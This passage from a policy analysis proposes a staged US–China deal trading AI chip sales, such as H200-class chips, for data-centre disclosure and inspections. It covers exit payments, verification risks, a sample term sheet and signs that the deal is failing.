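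The last column assumes that half of the $20 billion comes from information, which the supplier keeps, and half from the buyer's growing dependence on the chips, which the supplier can exploit whenever it stops. The second step then only just holds, and the third fails. A buyer that foresaw this would stop after the second step, but that shorter deal would fail too if half the disclosures brought the supplier half the benefit. Continuing would then be worth only $3.75 billion to the supplier, less than the $5 billion it could still gain by exploiting the buyer's dependence. Requiring the supplier to pay $5 billion for revoking without a breach would close the largest gap in this column, while a deal without steps would need a payment of $12.5 billion.

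If the supplier no longer expects new chip sales or useful inspections, it has no future benefits to lose by cutting off access. The staged deal should therefore continue after the fourth disclosure, with updates to the register and sales of newer chips.

### The case for keeping discretion

Many people in Washington would object to binding the United States at all. AI changes quickly, and a promise to keep selling a certain chip could look reckless three years later if someone had found an unexpected and dangerous use for it. BIS has already had a smaller version of this problem with its 2022 chip limits.

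A binding promise could still let the supplier leave for any reason if it pays. With an exit payment of $5 billion and future benefits of $7.5 billion from keeping the deal, the supplier would stop the chips only if doing so became worth more than $12.5 billion to it. This would deter it from revoking access over soybeans but still let it act on a serious danger. However, the buyer would lose access when the chips mattered most. It could ask for a larger exit payment, but at some point the supplier would refuse to sign.

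Verification may also fail. The buyer might defeat the location checks or hide a training run so well that nobody could prove a breach, and a supplier allowed to stop sales only for proven breaches on a closed list would have to keep selling to a cheating buyer. The agreement could partly address this by letting the supplier pause deliveries whenever verification fails, whoever caused the failure, so that it wouldn't have to prove the buyer's guilt. But the supplier could also falsely claim that the checks had failed, so outside engineers would have to test them. None of this helps with cheating that nobody notices, which is a good reason to limit the number of chips in each batch.

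American negotiators would probably take most seriously the objection that freedom to revoke licences is leverage. On this view, China will accept limits on AI only if the alternative is a race it is losing, so the United States should keep its advantage in chips until it has an agreement. This is a sound argument against selling chips with no conditions, but it is less convincing against a promise that takes effect as the buyer discloses its data centres, because the supplier gets that information in return for what it gives up.

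The threats that got inspectors into China were also narrow. In December 2008 and October 2022, Beijing could avoid the punishment by allowing the visits. If the United States can cut off chips for any reason, allowing inspections does less to protect China's supply, so Beijing has less reason to allow them. Washington also has other ways to put pressure on China, while China has little reason to trust American promises about chips.

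Binding itself would still take some leverage away from the United States. It couldn't threaten to withhold the promised chips in a crisis over Taiwan, for example, unless it had listed an armed attack among the grounds for cutting off access or was willing to pay for withholding them. For Nvidia's best chips, that is probably too much leverage to give up, at least until both sides have seen verification work for several years. The case for discretion is weaker for the H200. Washington has already licensed hundreds of thousands of them in return for 25% of the revenue, so it is hard to argue that they are too dangerous to promise for a few years in return for inspections.

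### A sample offer

The terms below are for chips in the H200's class. The dollar figures come from the running example, so negotiators would have to replace them with their own estimates.

| Subject | Term |
| --- | --- |
| Legal form | Both houses of Congress approve the agreement by statute. BIS must grant a licence within 30 days if the buyer meets the listed conditions. Other export rules and emergency powers don't apply to these sales. |
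| Chips | The supplier licenses a fixed number each year, at a fixed distance behind Nvidia's best. Nvidia signs a contract to deliver them. |
| Length | The agreement runs for five years. Each year adds another unless one side objects. |
| Steps | The buyer discloses a quarter of its computing power each year for four years and admits inspectors. Chips for that step follow within 60 days. |
| Breaches | Hidden data centres, missing chips, refused inspections and tampering count. An armed attack also permits a cut-off. Nothing else does. |
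| Decision | A panel with one member from each side and a chair from a third country decides by majority within 60 days, after a second inspection. |
| Correction | The buyer has 60 days to fix what it can. The supplier may pause deliveries meanwhile. If the panel misses its deadline, they resume. |
| Penalties | The supplier stops chips for the site, then the company, then the country. |
| Failed checks | If outside engineers confirm that verification no longer works, deliveries pause until it does. |
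| Delivered chips | They keep running and receive security updates unless they were part of a breach. They contain no remote switch that one government controls. |
| Leaving without a breach | The supplier delivers chips for another six months and pays the buyer $5 billion. |
| Deposit | The government's share of chip sales goes into an account at the Bank for International Settlements until it holds $5 billion. |
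| Minerals | China guarantees licences for rare earths and gallium for the same term. It may suspend them if the supplier stops the chips without a breach. A mineral dispute is no ground for stopping chips. |

The exit terms would give the buyer six months of chips, worth $5 billion to it, and a payment that brings the total to $10 billion, or a full year's benefit. The buyer could then accept a yearly revocation risk of about 39%, even if it had to make all its disclosures at the start.

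The $5 billion payment would only just offset the supplier's temptation to cut off access at the fourth step, when the buyer is most dependent. The account would reach that amount in a little over two years if sales resumed at the pace of autumn 2026. That would be soon enough, because the first two steps don't need a deposit and the third needs half as much. But officials would place less value on a deposit they didn't expect back for years. The minerals provide some extra protection as long as that part of the deal survives.

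Congress would probably object most to the duty to grant licences and the payment to China. If it refused both, the president could still offer the first step on his own, with a small batch of chips in return for correspondingly few disclosures. The buyer shouldn't go beyond that step if all it has is licences that BIS can revoke.

Several signs would suggest that the deal was failing before either side formally ended it:

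- BIS leaves applications unanswered, as it has with the equipment for Dalian, or asks for assurances that the agreement doesn't mention.
- American officials bring up the chips when they are negotiating about something else.
- The supplier misses a payment into the account, or Congress starts to debate spending the money.
- Either government wants to renew for months instead of years.
- The buyer keeps postponing inspections, or its register hardly changes while satellite images show new construction.
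- Chinese customs holds back chips that its own companies have ordered.
- The buyer asks for next year's chips early. It may only be short of computing power, but it may also expect the deal to end.

A year without any cases before the panel could mean that both sides were complying, or that inspectors had stopped reporting problems because their governments didn't want to hear about them. To help find out which, both governments could secretly arrange a small breach at a site, send inspectors there, and see whether they reported it.
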